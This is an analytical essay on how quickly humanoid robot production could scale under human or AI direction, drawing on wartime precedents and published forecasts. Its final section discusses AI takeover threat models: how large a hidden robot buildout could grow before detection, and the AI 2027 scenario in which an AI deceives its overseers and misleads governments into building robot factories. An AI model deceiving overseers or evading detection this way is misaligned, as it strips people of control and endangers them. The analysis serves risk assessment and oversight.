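UBTech, a Chinese company that supplies humanoids to factories, said early in 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. At 40 percent, a robot working 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift. Such a robot might be worth buying at the right price, but it would not make a factory's output grow faster if it shared a crowded line with people who worked more than twice as quickly.

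Agility's Digit, whose simple grippers have no human-like fingers, had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025. This is good evidence that a humanoid can do a narrow commercial job over a long period, but weak evidence about general-purpose robots.

All three sets of figures come from the makers, who choose which sites to publicise. The figures also cover a small part of manual work. None of the makers has shown one robot moving between many unfamiliar jobs for months at a time. Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker owned by Hyundai, are at least as far along as Tesla but face the same problems with hands, durability and AI.

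### Are bodies or brains the main limit?

Cotra leans towards the view that software is the main reason humanoids are not yet useful, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Kokotajlo agrees, though he told Todd that he was not an expert. He said in their discussion that a hand as dexterous as a human one was difficult but doable, and that someone had probably already made one as an expensive prototype. He thought nobody had yet written software that could use such a hand as skilfully as a person.

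Remote-controlled robots provide some evidence for their view. Students have built a two-armed robot on wheels from about $30,000 of parts, with simple grippers instead of fingers. With a person steering it, the robot has made coffee, emptied a dishwasher, folded laundry and cooked a meal, so its body was evidently good enough for those chores when a human supplied the intelligence. But it was a single machine, and a successful demonstration is little evidence of how many hours it could work before something broke.

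Kokotajlo also sets a lower standard for the body. A robot for factory and construction work could wear out after a year, have thick fingers, handle some things at half a person's speed and often need plugging in, and still meet it. Many jobs don't require legs either. On a flat factory floor, a wheeled base is less likely to fall over than legs and can carry a heavier battery.

Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs. But he also thinks the easiest jobs for such a robot are often ones a simpler machine can do better. For example, a robot arm bolted to the floor might do 90 percent of a task while a person brings it boxes of parts. The case for making a billion humanoids therefore depends largely on jobs that simpler machines can't do, and many of those need good hands.

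The usefulness of a fast production ramp depends on whether software or the robot's body is the main limit. If software is, a company can build robots early and update them later. If the body is, each improvement has to go through toolmakers, suppliers and the factory, and building early leaves the company with a stock of robots that need repair or replacement.

A sudden advance in software could greatly increase demand for robots. But even perfect software would not immediately supply a large workforce, because few humanoids exist to run it. Makers produced about 16,000 in 2025 and shipped about 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. That is about 54,000 in total, compared with the 42,000 people who worked at Willow Run alone, and many of the robots are used in entertainment or research.

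Cotra suggests that once everyone agrees that a robot body is good enough, forecasters could extrapolate its production growth as they do for batteries and solar panels. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs tend to fall predictably once production grows, but thinks repair is harder to forecast. He expects that going from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots will take 10 to 20 years.

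The reports about Tesla support both sides. Hands break, which is a hardware problem. The robots can also take days to learn basic tasks despite hundreds of thousands of hours of training data. That looks like a software problem, but if the data lack information about touch, as Brooks would expect, it could be partly a hardware problem too.

### How to tell which is holding robots back

A robot maker could test whether software or hardware is holding its robots back by having skilled people operate them remotely in a real factory for several months, then having the AI do the same jobs with the same machines. If the human operators worked almost as fast as ordinary workers and the AI worked at a third of that speed, software would be the main limit. If the operators also dropped parts, or had to stop every few days for repairs, the problem would be in the hardware.

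The test could mislead if the operators had poor controls, because a person who can't feel what the robot is touching may do badly with a hand that an AI could use well. The maker could check by giving the operators force feedback or by running the same software on a better hand. If a more sensitive hand greatly improved the results after retraining, Brooks's concern about touch would look well founded.

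Maintenance records would also help if they listed every stop and its cause, the hours worked since the previous stop, the time and parts needed for the repair, and how often a person had to step in. They would need to cover every robot at the site, because a maker could otherwise report only its best machines.

Cotra would like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and of humanoid production. She also asks whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, only cost would remain a problem, and it might fall as output grew. If nobody could build one at any price, more factories would not help. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. If all three improved quickly, he would expect robots to replace human labour sooner.

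In October, Musk promised that within a month or two he would release a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. Such a video could be good evidence about the software, especially if outsiders chose the tasks. A buyer would need the repair records to judge whether the hands last longer than a month.

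## What direction by AI could replace

Most of the comparison so far assumes that people run the buildout. If advanced AI ran it, it would have advantages that no wartime economy had. In 1942 the United States had a limited number of good production engineers, and each could work on one problem at a time. A company with an AI system as good as its best engineer could run thousands of copies day and night, and share what one copy learned with all the others. These copies could design the robot, its tools and the factory, as well as coach workers and plan the use of materials.

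### Guesses at the speed-up

Todd guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, could make a buildout 2 to 10 times faster than any in history, though he doesn't derive the range. He says that AI could manage factory construction and that the first robots could work on new factories around the clock.

Kokotajlo guessed that annual production of humanoids would reach a billion within about a year of superintelligence. He imagines an AI system that studies two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, and within a week produces a plan for refitting existing factories. Carrying out the plan takes six months and raises output from 10,000 robots a year to a million. At the same pace, output would reach a billion nine months later. He also assumes the government waives red tape, so some of the speed comes from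 official permission rather than intelligence.

His guess is close to the top of Todd's range. Denain and Rivière give 2.8-fold annual growth for American fighters in the war. At that rate, going from 50,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 9.6 years. A twofold speed-up would cut that to 4.8 years, and a tenfold one to just under a year.

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote a few months later, has robot production growing far more slowly. It describes a conversion like that of the Second World War, "except faster", in special economic zones where AI acts as central planner. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That is 12 million a year, about an eightieth of Kokotajlo's earlier figure after the same length of time. Neither figure is derived, so the difference mostly shows how rough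 these guesses are.

### Kokotajlo's reasons

Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to need much less practice than a human company. Practice mattered a great deal in the war, when the labour needed for a B-29 fell by more than four-fifths. Suppose an AI system learned ten times as much from each robot it built. After 100,000 robots it would know what a human-run firm knows after a million, which is 3.3 doublings of output further on. If each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth, as Todd assumes, the robot would cost

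0.8^3.3 ≈ 0.48

times as much, or about half. That is a large advantage, but a company gets it only once, and each later doubling still saves a fifth. A reader of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion thought a superintelligence should also save more with each doubling. It might, but nobody has data on how a superintelligence learns to manufacture.

His second reason is the gap between Elon Musk's companies and their competitors. Kokotajlo's impression is that SpaceX moves about five times as fast as Blue Origin, a rival rocket company, and he expects superintelligence to be at least as far ahead of Musk as Musk is ahead of typical competitors. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compared 203 NASA and SpaceX missions. From the decision to build until completion, SpaceX projects took 49 months on average and NASA's took 82, so SpaceX was about 1.7 times as fast,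 at about a tenth of the cost. This is a reason to doubt that a fivefold gap is typical, though it doesn't refute Kokotajlo's impression, because NASA isn't Blue Origin. If superintelligence were 1.7 times as fast as SpaceX, a 49-month project would take 29 months, compared with ten if it were five times as fast.

One of their examples, Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, does fit his figure. It began earning revenue in under a year, and they say this would take about five years with conventional methods.

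Ansar and Flyvbjerg attribute SpaceX's speed to repeatable designs that it improved in small steps. SpaceX built its first Merlin engine within three years, after several failures, whereas a new rocket engine had usually taken at least seven. An AI system could adopt this approach, but it would still have to build and test the engines. Musk's methods have not yet produced a durable hand for Optimus.

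Kokotajlo's third argument is that estimates based on historical cases like the wartime ramp-up, sped up perhaps fivefold, should be the slowest we expect when superintelligence directs every level of the work. He puts molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble products, at the fast extreme.

The lower-bound argument is sound if the AI starts with the same resources as the people it replaces, because it could at least copy their plan. But wartime managers had spare workers, government orders and, for most products, a working example. A brilliant manager without grinding machines may make fewer gearboxes than an ordinary manager who has them. A fairer lower bound is how many robots human managers could produce, which Denain and Rivière put at 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand. The lower-bound argument doesn't support the fivefold speed-up,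 which is a separate guess.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It suggests choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long development would take, an approach that works for a robot factory as well as for nanotechnology.

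### Time that thinking cannot shorten

Some of the time needed to set up a factory goes on thinking, such as designing parts, comparing suppliers and working out why a test failed. The rest goes on physical work and waiting. Concrete has to cure, ships have to cross oceans, and a robot hand has to run for 2,000 hours before anyone has seen it last that long, which takes 83 days even without a break. If Tf is the fixed time, Tv is the time that more or faster thinking can compress, and k is the speed-up of the thinking, the total time is

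T = Tf + Tv/k

Suppose a company wants to turn a car plant into a robot factory, and each step has to wait for the one before. The months below are illustrative assumptions.

| Stage | Thinking | Physical work and waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the robot, its tools and the production line | 6 | 1 |
| Making and delivering machines and moulds | 1 | 4 |
| Clearing and refitting the building | 1 | 3 |
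| Installing, calibrating and trial running | 2 | 2 |
| Testing for wear and fixing faults | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

With people in charge, the project takes 24 months. The next table shows how long it takes as thinking speeds up, first with 12 months of fixed time and then with 6.

| Speed-up of thinking (k) | Total with 12 fixed months | Total with 6 fixed months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 18 |
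| 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 10 | 13.2 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 12.1 | 6.1 |

Making the AI ten times faster saves almost 11 months, but making it another ten times faster saves only one more month. At that point, halving the fixed time saves six months. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which AI researchers think about 50 times as fast as people. Even they would need more than 12 months for this project unless they shortened the physical work.

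Faster thinking alone can speed up a buildout by at most a factor of the original total time divided by the fixed time. Doubling the speed, the bottom of Todd's range, requires that no more than half of the original time be fixed, and a tenfold speed-up requires that less than a tenth be fixed. Tesla took 46 days just to dismantle its car lines at Fremont, which is more than a twentieth of a 24-month project.

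### How far AI could shrink the fixed time

A good engineer also looks for ways to avoid physical steps, and a superintelligence might find many ways that people have missed. It could test designs in simulation, run many trials at once, or choose a robot that is simpler to make.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) tested some of this on real robots. With human feedback, AI coding agents first wrote software that reset each task and checked whether the robot had succeeded. The agents then did the research on their own, reading papers, rewriting the training code, trying it on two-armed robots and studying the logs. The robots reached a 99 percent success rate on delicate jobs such as cutting a zip tie and putting pins into holes four millimetres wide. A run counted as a success if the robot managed the job within eight retries. So AI can already do a good deal of the thinking in robot software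 development.

Simulation was an unreliable substitute for real trials. All three agents that Xiao and colleagues compared learned to push a T-shaped block into place in a simulator, but two failed with a real robot and block. The simulator left out how friction and the movement of objects vary from trial to trial. Simulators are likely to be better at modeling the layout of a production line, where engineers know the sizes and speeds of the machines, than a fingertip that slips or slowly wears down.

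Parallel trials helped more. With eight robots instead of one, the agents learned the block task in about two hours instead of five, and the pin task in about 40 minutes instead of more than 90. Eight times as many robots made the research a little over twice as fast. If part of the block task divides evenly among robots and the rest can't be divided, these times imply that the task would take at least about 1.6 hours with any number of robots. The robots also stood idle while the agents read logs and wrote code, so agents that thought faster would have saved some time too.

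Running more machines at once is less useful for finding wear than for finding random faults. A company could run 100 robot hands for 20 hours each and collect 2,000 hours of data in a day. That would reveal many random faults, but not that a gear wears out after 1,500 hours. Engineers can speed up wear by running the hand under heavier loads, but then it might break in a way it wouldn't in normal use.

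The *ENPIRE* experiments changed only the robots' software, and after a failed attempt the robot could reset the scene and try again. A gearbox maker testing a new way of grinding has to get the machine, make the parts and run them until they fail. The *ENPIRE* results are good evidence that AI can shorten the development of robot skills, but they provide little evidence about how quickly it could bring a new gearbox plant into operation.

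Simpler designs could save the most time. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) thinks capable AI could do a lot with crude hardware. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Robots also don't need to hold tools made for human hands, because a factory can mount the tool directly on the arm. Denain and Rivière similarly note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with simple grippers. A robot with fewer joints needs fewer precision gearboxes and has fewer parts to test. The Liberty ship's old-fashioned engine is a wartime precedent for choosing a simpler design.

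The buildings could be simpler too. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder discusses why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. A company that expects to replace a factory within three years has little reason to build one that lasts 40.

If such measures halved the fixed time in the example and thinking became ten times faster, the project would take 7.2 months instead of 24, a speed-up of 3.3. A speed-up of two to four therefore seems plausible for a first wave of factories. To finish ten times faster, the company would have to do all the physical work in a little over two months.

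### Robots building robots

Once robots can do factory and construction work, they can help make more robots. Denain and Rivière leave this out of their main estimates. They expect it to become crucial, but only after the first few waves of production have put many capable robots to work.

Replacing assembly workers might not take many robots. A robot that works at human speed for 20 hours a day does as much work in a year as 3.7 people. About 33,000 such robots could replace the 120,000 operators in Denain and Rivière's highest estimate for a buildout of ten million robots a year, and factories producing at that rate would make 33,000 in little more than a day. But robots on the assembly line would not relieve a shortage of gearboxes. To speed up growth by much, robots would also have to make gearboxes and the machines that grind the gears, and build the factories that produce those machines.

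Forethought calls this feedback an "industrial explosion" and measures it by how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years. With today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, it estimates an initial doubling time of about a year, using two methods:

- **Output of existing capital.** American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. At that rate the capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten this to one year or less.
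- **Payback.** A robot that works day and night, as well as a very productive person, might do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. New factories would take longer than that to build, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one because AI would make planning and management cheaper.

Forethought rightly gives the second method less weight, because a robot can pay for itself quickly just because robots are scarce, and the money it earns can't buy gearboxes that haven't been made yet. It also concludes at one point that the initial doubling time is probably a few years, which is more cautious than its headline estimate.

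Growth could then accelerate, because robots would get cheaper to make as their numbers grew. Forethought expects the doubling time to halve after every one to five doublings. Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year. Starting from the same pace, it would take 7.5 years if the doubling time halved after every five doublings, and about two years if it halved after each one.

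AI 2027 also arrives at a doubling time of about a year, noting that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't make its own steel, tyres or machine tools, and an economy that reproduced itself would also have to copy the plants that make them.

Binder uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast they could all expand together if machines did all the work. He estimates that output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.

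That rate applies only once the economy is producing the right mix of goods. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools and hardly any autonomous robots, so Binder expects the first doubling to take several years. Machine tools were also among the first goods to run short in 1940. He thinks robot production could go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, which is much faster than today's forecasts but far short of Kokotajlo's guess.

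Binder assumes that AI can do any work people can, and he doesn't consider robot hardware a bottleneck. He argues that if machines could do all but one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining task. The wartime record suggests that this move would be harder than his argument implies, since Britain's factories were short of skilled workers long before they were short of labour in general. If the remaining task were making precise moulds, most of the people freed from other jobs would need years of practice.

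The industrial explosion could in principle become much faster. Forethought notes that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence, because nobody knows whether they hold for machines. A later part of Binder's series, *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, derives a physical limit from energy. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces ten a day needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it, so an economy running on such panels could not grow faster than the panels could generate the energy to replace themselves. These limits are too remote to affect the first billion robots, which depend on much slower processes such as building factories and making gearboxes.

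### From a working prototype to mass deployment

Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a fully capable prototype to mass deployment does not assume AI will stay weak. In her debate with Lee, Cotra recalls him saying that AI might be clever enough to run its own supply chain within ten years but would not have enough bodies to do it.

The forecasts differ partly because they start and finish at different points.

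| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | A billion robots a year | About 1 year |
| AI 2027 | Superintelligence | 12 million robots a year | About 1 year |
| Denain and Rivière | Surge in demand, with people in charge | 5–10 million humanoids a year | 3 years |
| Binder | AI that can do all human work | Tens of millions of robots | A few years |
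| Lee | Fully capable prototype | 100 million to a billion robots in use | 10–20 years |

Lee bases his range on products that worked well long before they became common. Waymo has working driverless cars, but he expects it to take years to build enough of them and get regulators' approval. He also thinks many jobs will keep needing a person on site for the last 1 percent of the work. For example, a worker in Texas can't free a jammed machine at a mine in Chile.

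AI direction would weaken some of these reasons. Low profits may have held back Starship's delivery robots, but a robot that could replace a factory worker might be very profitable. AI could also design robots that are easier to repair and tell a person on site how to fix them. AI would be less able to speed up regulators, or to prove in a month that a robot lasts for years. If AI runs the buildout, the lower end of Lee's range is easier to defend than the upper end, and with superintelligence even ten years may be too long.

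Lee's emphasis on repair still matters, because the number of robots at work depends on how long they last as well as how fast factories make them. If factories made a million robots a month, as in *AI 2027*, and each lasted a month, no more than about a million would ever be in use at once. If each lasted three years, there would eventually be 36 million.

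## A hidden or unauthorised buildout

Kokotajlo's guess of annual production of a billion robots within a year of superintelligence assumes that the government waives red tape, perhaps because the AI has persuaded officials. If officials never agreed to the buildout, or never knew about it, the people or AI system behind it would lack most of the conditions that made wartime production fast.

Such a buildout is hypothetical. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems, though Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own. Forethought argues that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure.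 If so, how fast an unauthorised project could build affects how soon a takeover could happen.

### Building without consent

An unauthorised robot maker could not stop anyone else's production or claim scarce materials. It would have to buy gearboxes at the market price, from sellers who could refuse or ask what they were for.

A hidden or unauthorised buildout would also lack public money. The wartime government bore most of the loss when a plant turned out to be useless. In an open commercial buildout, investors might bear that risk, but a project that could not explain its plans would have trouble attracting them.

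Hiring would be harder too, and everyone who left would take some knowledge of the project with them. At the rate Ford lost people from Willow Run, a hidden factory with 800 workers would lose about 450 a year.

The robots would also get less testing. Many of the B-29's faults appeared only once the Army was flying it in large numbers. Robots also need field use because their software learns from it. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, identifies data as the main constraint on robots' skill at handling objects. It cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for such work use only about 1 percent as much computing power as leading AI models in other fields. Robots working in thousands of warehouses would collect far more varied data than robots confined to one site.

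An AI system could do much of the engineering and management itself, so fewer people would need to know the plan. But it would still need people to install machines and grind gears until it had robots that could do that work.

### How large a hidden factory could be

Figures from Denain and Rivière allow a rough estimate of how conspicuous a robot factory would be. They assume that a factory makes about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, and that each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, of which the world makes about three million a year. For N robots a year:

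floor space = N / 0.09

share of the world's planetary reducers = 6N / 3,000,000

The table also gives the number of factory workers. The lower figures are based on staffing at car plants, and the higher ones are based on Agility's plan for RoboFab.

| Humanoids a year | Floor space (square feet) | Share of world planetary reducer output | Factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 2% | 80–800 |
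| 100,000 | 1.1 million | 20% | 800–8,000 |
| 1 million | 11 million | 200% | 8,000–79,000 |

A factory making 10,000 humanoids a year would cover about one and a half football pitches. Its size and its share of the world's gearboxes wouldn't make it stand out, although its output would be about a fifth of what Counterpoint projects for the whole world in 2026.

Secretly building a million robots a year is implausible. The factories would cover about a square kilometre and need twice as many planetary reducers as the world now makes. Someone would first have to double that output, or triple it if existing customers kept buying as many as they do now. Reducer makers, their toolmakers and the other buyers would all notice.

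The most reasonable threshold is around 100,000 robots a year. A new customer taking a fifth of world output would delay other firms' orders and probably push up prices. The factory might employ thousands of people, and its suppliers would employ many more.

This estimate assumes the project buys its reducers from outside firms, uses a design like the one Denain and Rivière describe, and starts from current world output. A robot with fewer joints would need fewer reducers. RoboFab is an early factory, so a mature one might produce the same output in much less space.

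The assumption about world output matters most. Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand. A million humanoids a year would then need only 7 to 20 percent of the world's planetary reducer output, so the line could move up to around that number. A large secret project would therefore be more plausible after an open robot boom than before one.

### German rearmament in the 1920s

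The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men after the First World War and banned it from having tanks or an air force. From 1921 the army worked around the ban with help from Soviet Russia. The aircraft maker Junkers ran a factory near Moscow, and a secret flying school at Lipetsk trained German pilots from 1926 to 1933.

The programme stayed small. Lipetsk trained about 120 fighter pilots. German companies hesitated to invest in the Soviet ventures, which made little progress. In 1928 the cabinet approved a larger plan, worth 350 million marks, to equip 16 divisions in an emergency. By the spring of 1931 the army had ten tanks, all still being tested. Secrecy limited the programme, but so did a shortage of money, especially once the Depression began.

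The secret did not last long either. The army's commander and the chancellor knew from the start, but the rest of the government learned the details only gradually. *German Armaments*, a newspaper report from March 1925, quotes the military writer Colonel Repington on a report by Allied inspectors. The inspectors had found breaches of the treaty despite relentless obstruction, mainly through surprise visits. Repington thought they had probably found only a small part of what existed.

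The Manchester Guardian exposed Germany's military cooperation with the Soviet Union on 3 December 1926. Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024), an extract from a history by Frank McDonough, explains that the newspaper's Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt, had obtained details of the agreement to build military aircraft factories. The German government fell that month, but its successor cooperated with the army, and the Allied inspectors left Germany at the end of February 1927.

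Germany's secret rearmament was exposed after about five years, but it continued. The state kept paying for it and punished people who wrote about it. In 1931 a court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky and the journalist Walter Kreiser to 18 months in prison for revealing that the army was building an air force. A robot company that broke the law would have no such protection, and a government that discovered the company's factory could close it.

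Germany rearmed on a much larger scale after the Nazis took power in 1933. Hitler announced the programme in 1935, so the large buildup was officially secret for only about two years.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project of 1942 to 1945 is the best precedent for secret production on a large scale. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, compared with $3 billion for the B-29 bomber. One uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had more than five million square feet of floor space, roughly half of what would be needed to build a million humanoids a year.

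The US government kept the Manhattan Project secret from the public for about three years, until it announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Most workers did not know what they were making. A few leaders in Congress learned of the project in 1944, and Harry Truman got a full account only after he became president in April 1945. By then, Soviet spies had been reporting on it for years.

Nobody could have hidden the plants from the people who lived nearby. Oak Ridge grew from farmland into a town of about 75,000. The government mostly hid the plants' purpose, which was easier in a country full of new war plants whose products were also secret.

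The project also had government help that an unauthorised buildout would lack. Donald Nelson of the War Production Board let it use the highest priority rating for materials when necessary. The Treasury lent it more than 14,000 tons of silver to use in place of scarce copper. Recruiters could hire openly for war work, and wartime censors asked newspapers not to write about the project. The project shows that a government can conceal the purpose of very large factories, but it is weak evidence that anyone could do the same without a government's help.

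### How many robots a takeover would need

If each robot lasted three years, a hidden factory making 10,000 humanoids a year could sustain a modest force of at most 30,000. Whether that is enough depends on what the robots are for, and published analyses of AI takeover differ a good deal on this.

The most demanding standard is that AI could survive without people. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra describes a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to maintain power plants, mine quartz, make chips and build more robots. In her debate with Lee, Cotra says this would take millions of robot bodies. To keep even one million robots working, factories would have to replace about 333,000 a year, which would use two-thirds of the world's present output of planetary reducers. A hidden buildout could not plausibly reach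 that scale today.

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied what AI would need to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team found that AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing;
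- the ability to carry on without human support as society collapsed.

The team thinks extinction would be very hard but not impossible to bring about, and that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. Only the last clearly requires something like a robot workforce. AI might meet the second by taking control of systems that people had already built.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on AI risk, replies in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that extinction is the wrong test, because someone who wants power only needs to make resistance look hopeless. It notes that the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. It argues that once AI had control, it could take as long as it liked over anything else.

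The distinction matters, but the example understates the force required. The Dutch surrendered to an army of millions that had already overrun much of the country, and Germany had built that army largely in the open after 1935. Few people died at Rotterdam relative to the population, but the forces behind the threat made it credible.

Still, AI might need far fewer robots if people did the physical work. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep control while depending on humans for key tasks. It might also manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure it needed. Coefficient Giving notes that most ways for AI to cause physical harm now depend on people acting for it, and that the most dangerous actions require several people to agree. It adds that robotic systems far short of an army could still pose catastrophic risks. Counting robots is therefore a good way to judge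 whether AI could do without people, but a poor way to judge how dangerous it is.

A base for such an effort would also have to survive discovery. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* examines an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, in which AI systems gather resources at physical sites safe from human interference. Once somebody found a hidden factory, its owner would need political protection, as the German army had, or enough force to keep the authorities out.

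### Robots built with permission

The main objection is that nobody would need to hide the factories, because governments and buyers already want capable robots. Forethought expects huge incentives to build them, since cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and raise living standards, and rival states would compete for the military technology it made possible. An AI system or company with a hostile aim could help build the robots openly and hide only what it meant to do with them.

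AI 2027 describes how this might happen. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that researchers suspect a leading American company's AI of working against them. The evidence is inconclusive, a Chinese rival is two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system. The system then designs a more capable successor that is loyal to it.

The successor might be able to stage a coup, but it prefers to work through existing institutions because people might still switch it off. It convinces the American military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, while a Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both governments create special economic zones for robot factories. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay. The successor conceals its purpose until 2030, when it turns against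 humanity.

This restores most of the wartime conditions. The zones have spare workers, plentiful money and official support, and they can trade with the rest of the economy for whatever they lack. The scenario is a story, and it compares predicting such an AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But the AI needs no exotic ability to win officials' consent, because they approve the factories for the same reasons they might if it were trustworthy.

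People in the scenario also have a chance to stop. The warning signs appear before the robot factories are built, and two changed votes would have reversed the committee's decision. The scenario's outcome depends more on how officials respond to ambiguous evidence than on how quickly anyone can convert a car plant.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a separate RAND paper, that millions of robots bought for ordinary uses, including driverless cars and drones, could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI that did not build them. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they see few restrictions that would carry no economic cost. They mainly suggest designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines over general ones, requiring minimum levels of security and banning the most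 dangerous combinations of abilities.

Selling a million robots does not give the maker control of them, however. Owners might run other companies' software, keep some machines off the internet, or stop buying spare parts. Anyone planning to misuse the robots would have to gain control of many different systems at about the same time and keep the machines working afterwards. This would be easier if one company supplied most of the robots and their software.

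### Hidden factories, hidden scale and hidden intent

A buildout could be hidden in three ways. The factories themselves could be secret. They could be public but make more robots than their owners admit. Or the factories and their output could both be public while the purpose stays secret. The table shows how far each of the five wartime conditions could be present.

| Wartime condition | Hidden factories | Hidden scale | Hidden intent |
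|---|---|---|---|
| Spare workers | Few, because hiring is risky | Open hiring for the declared output | Open hiring |
| Plant and tools | Small sites and a small share of scarce parts | Ample for the declared output | Same as any open buildout |
| Contracts | No public money and few investors | Finance for the declared output | Private and perhaps public money |
| Government orders | None | Only for the declared output | Possible if officials support the buildout |
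| Settled designs | Little field testing | Testing of the declared robots | Full testing by customers |

All five disanalogies with wartime production apply most strongly to hidden factories. Wartime growth rates are almost irrelevant to such factories, because those rates came from an economy that a government had openly reorganised.

The size of a hidden buildout is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know how many robots the industry makes even when no one is known to be hiding production. Counterpoint's worldwide count for the first half of 2026 and the Chinese industry committee's count for China alone differ by roughly 18,000 robots, far more than the 5,000 that a factory making 10,000 a year would produce in those six months.

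That uncertainty would matter less as the hidden output grew. A firm that declared 100,000 robots but made 300,000 would need three times as many gearboxes as its declared output required, and its suppliers would have records of the sales. A few companies make most precision gearboxes, so a government could check a robot maker's figures fairly well by requiring those companies to report large sales. The check would be weaker for a firm that made its own gearboxes.

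If only the intent is hidden, secrecy does almost nothing to slow production. The remaining disanalogies, such as the shortage of gearboxes and the lack of a proven design, would affect any robot buildout. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, three years after a surge in demand, would apply unchanged. If each robot lasted three years, that rate would eventually produce a working fleet of 15 to 30 million, compared with 30,000 from the hidden factory.
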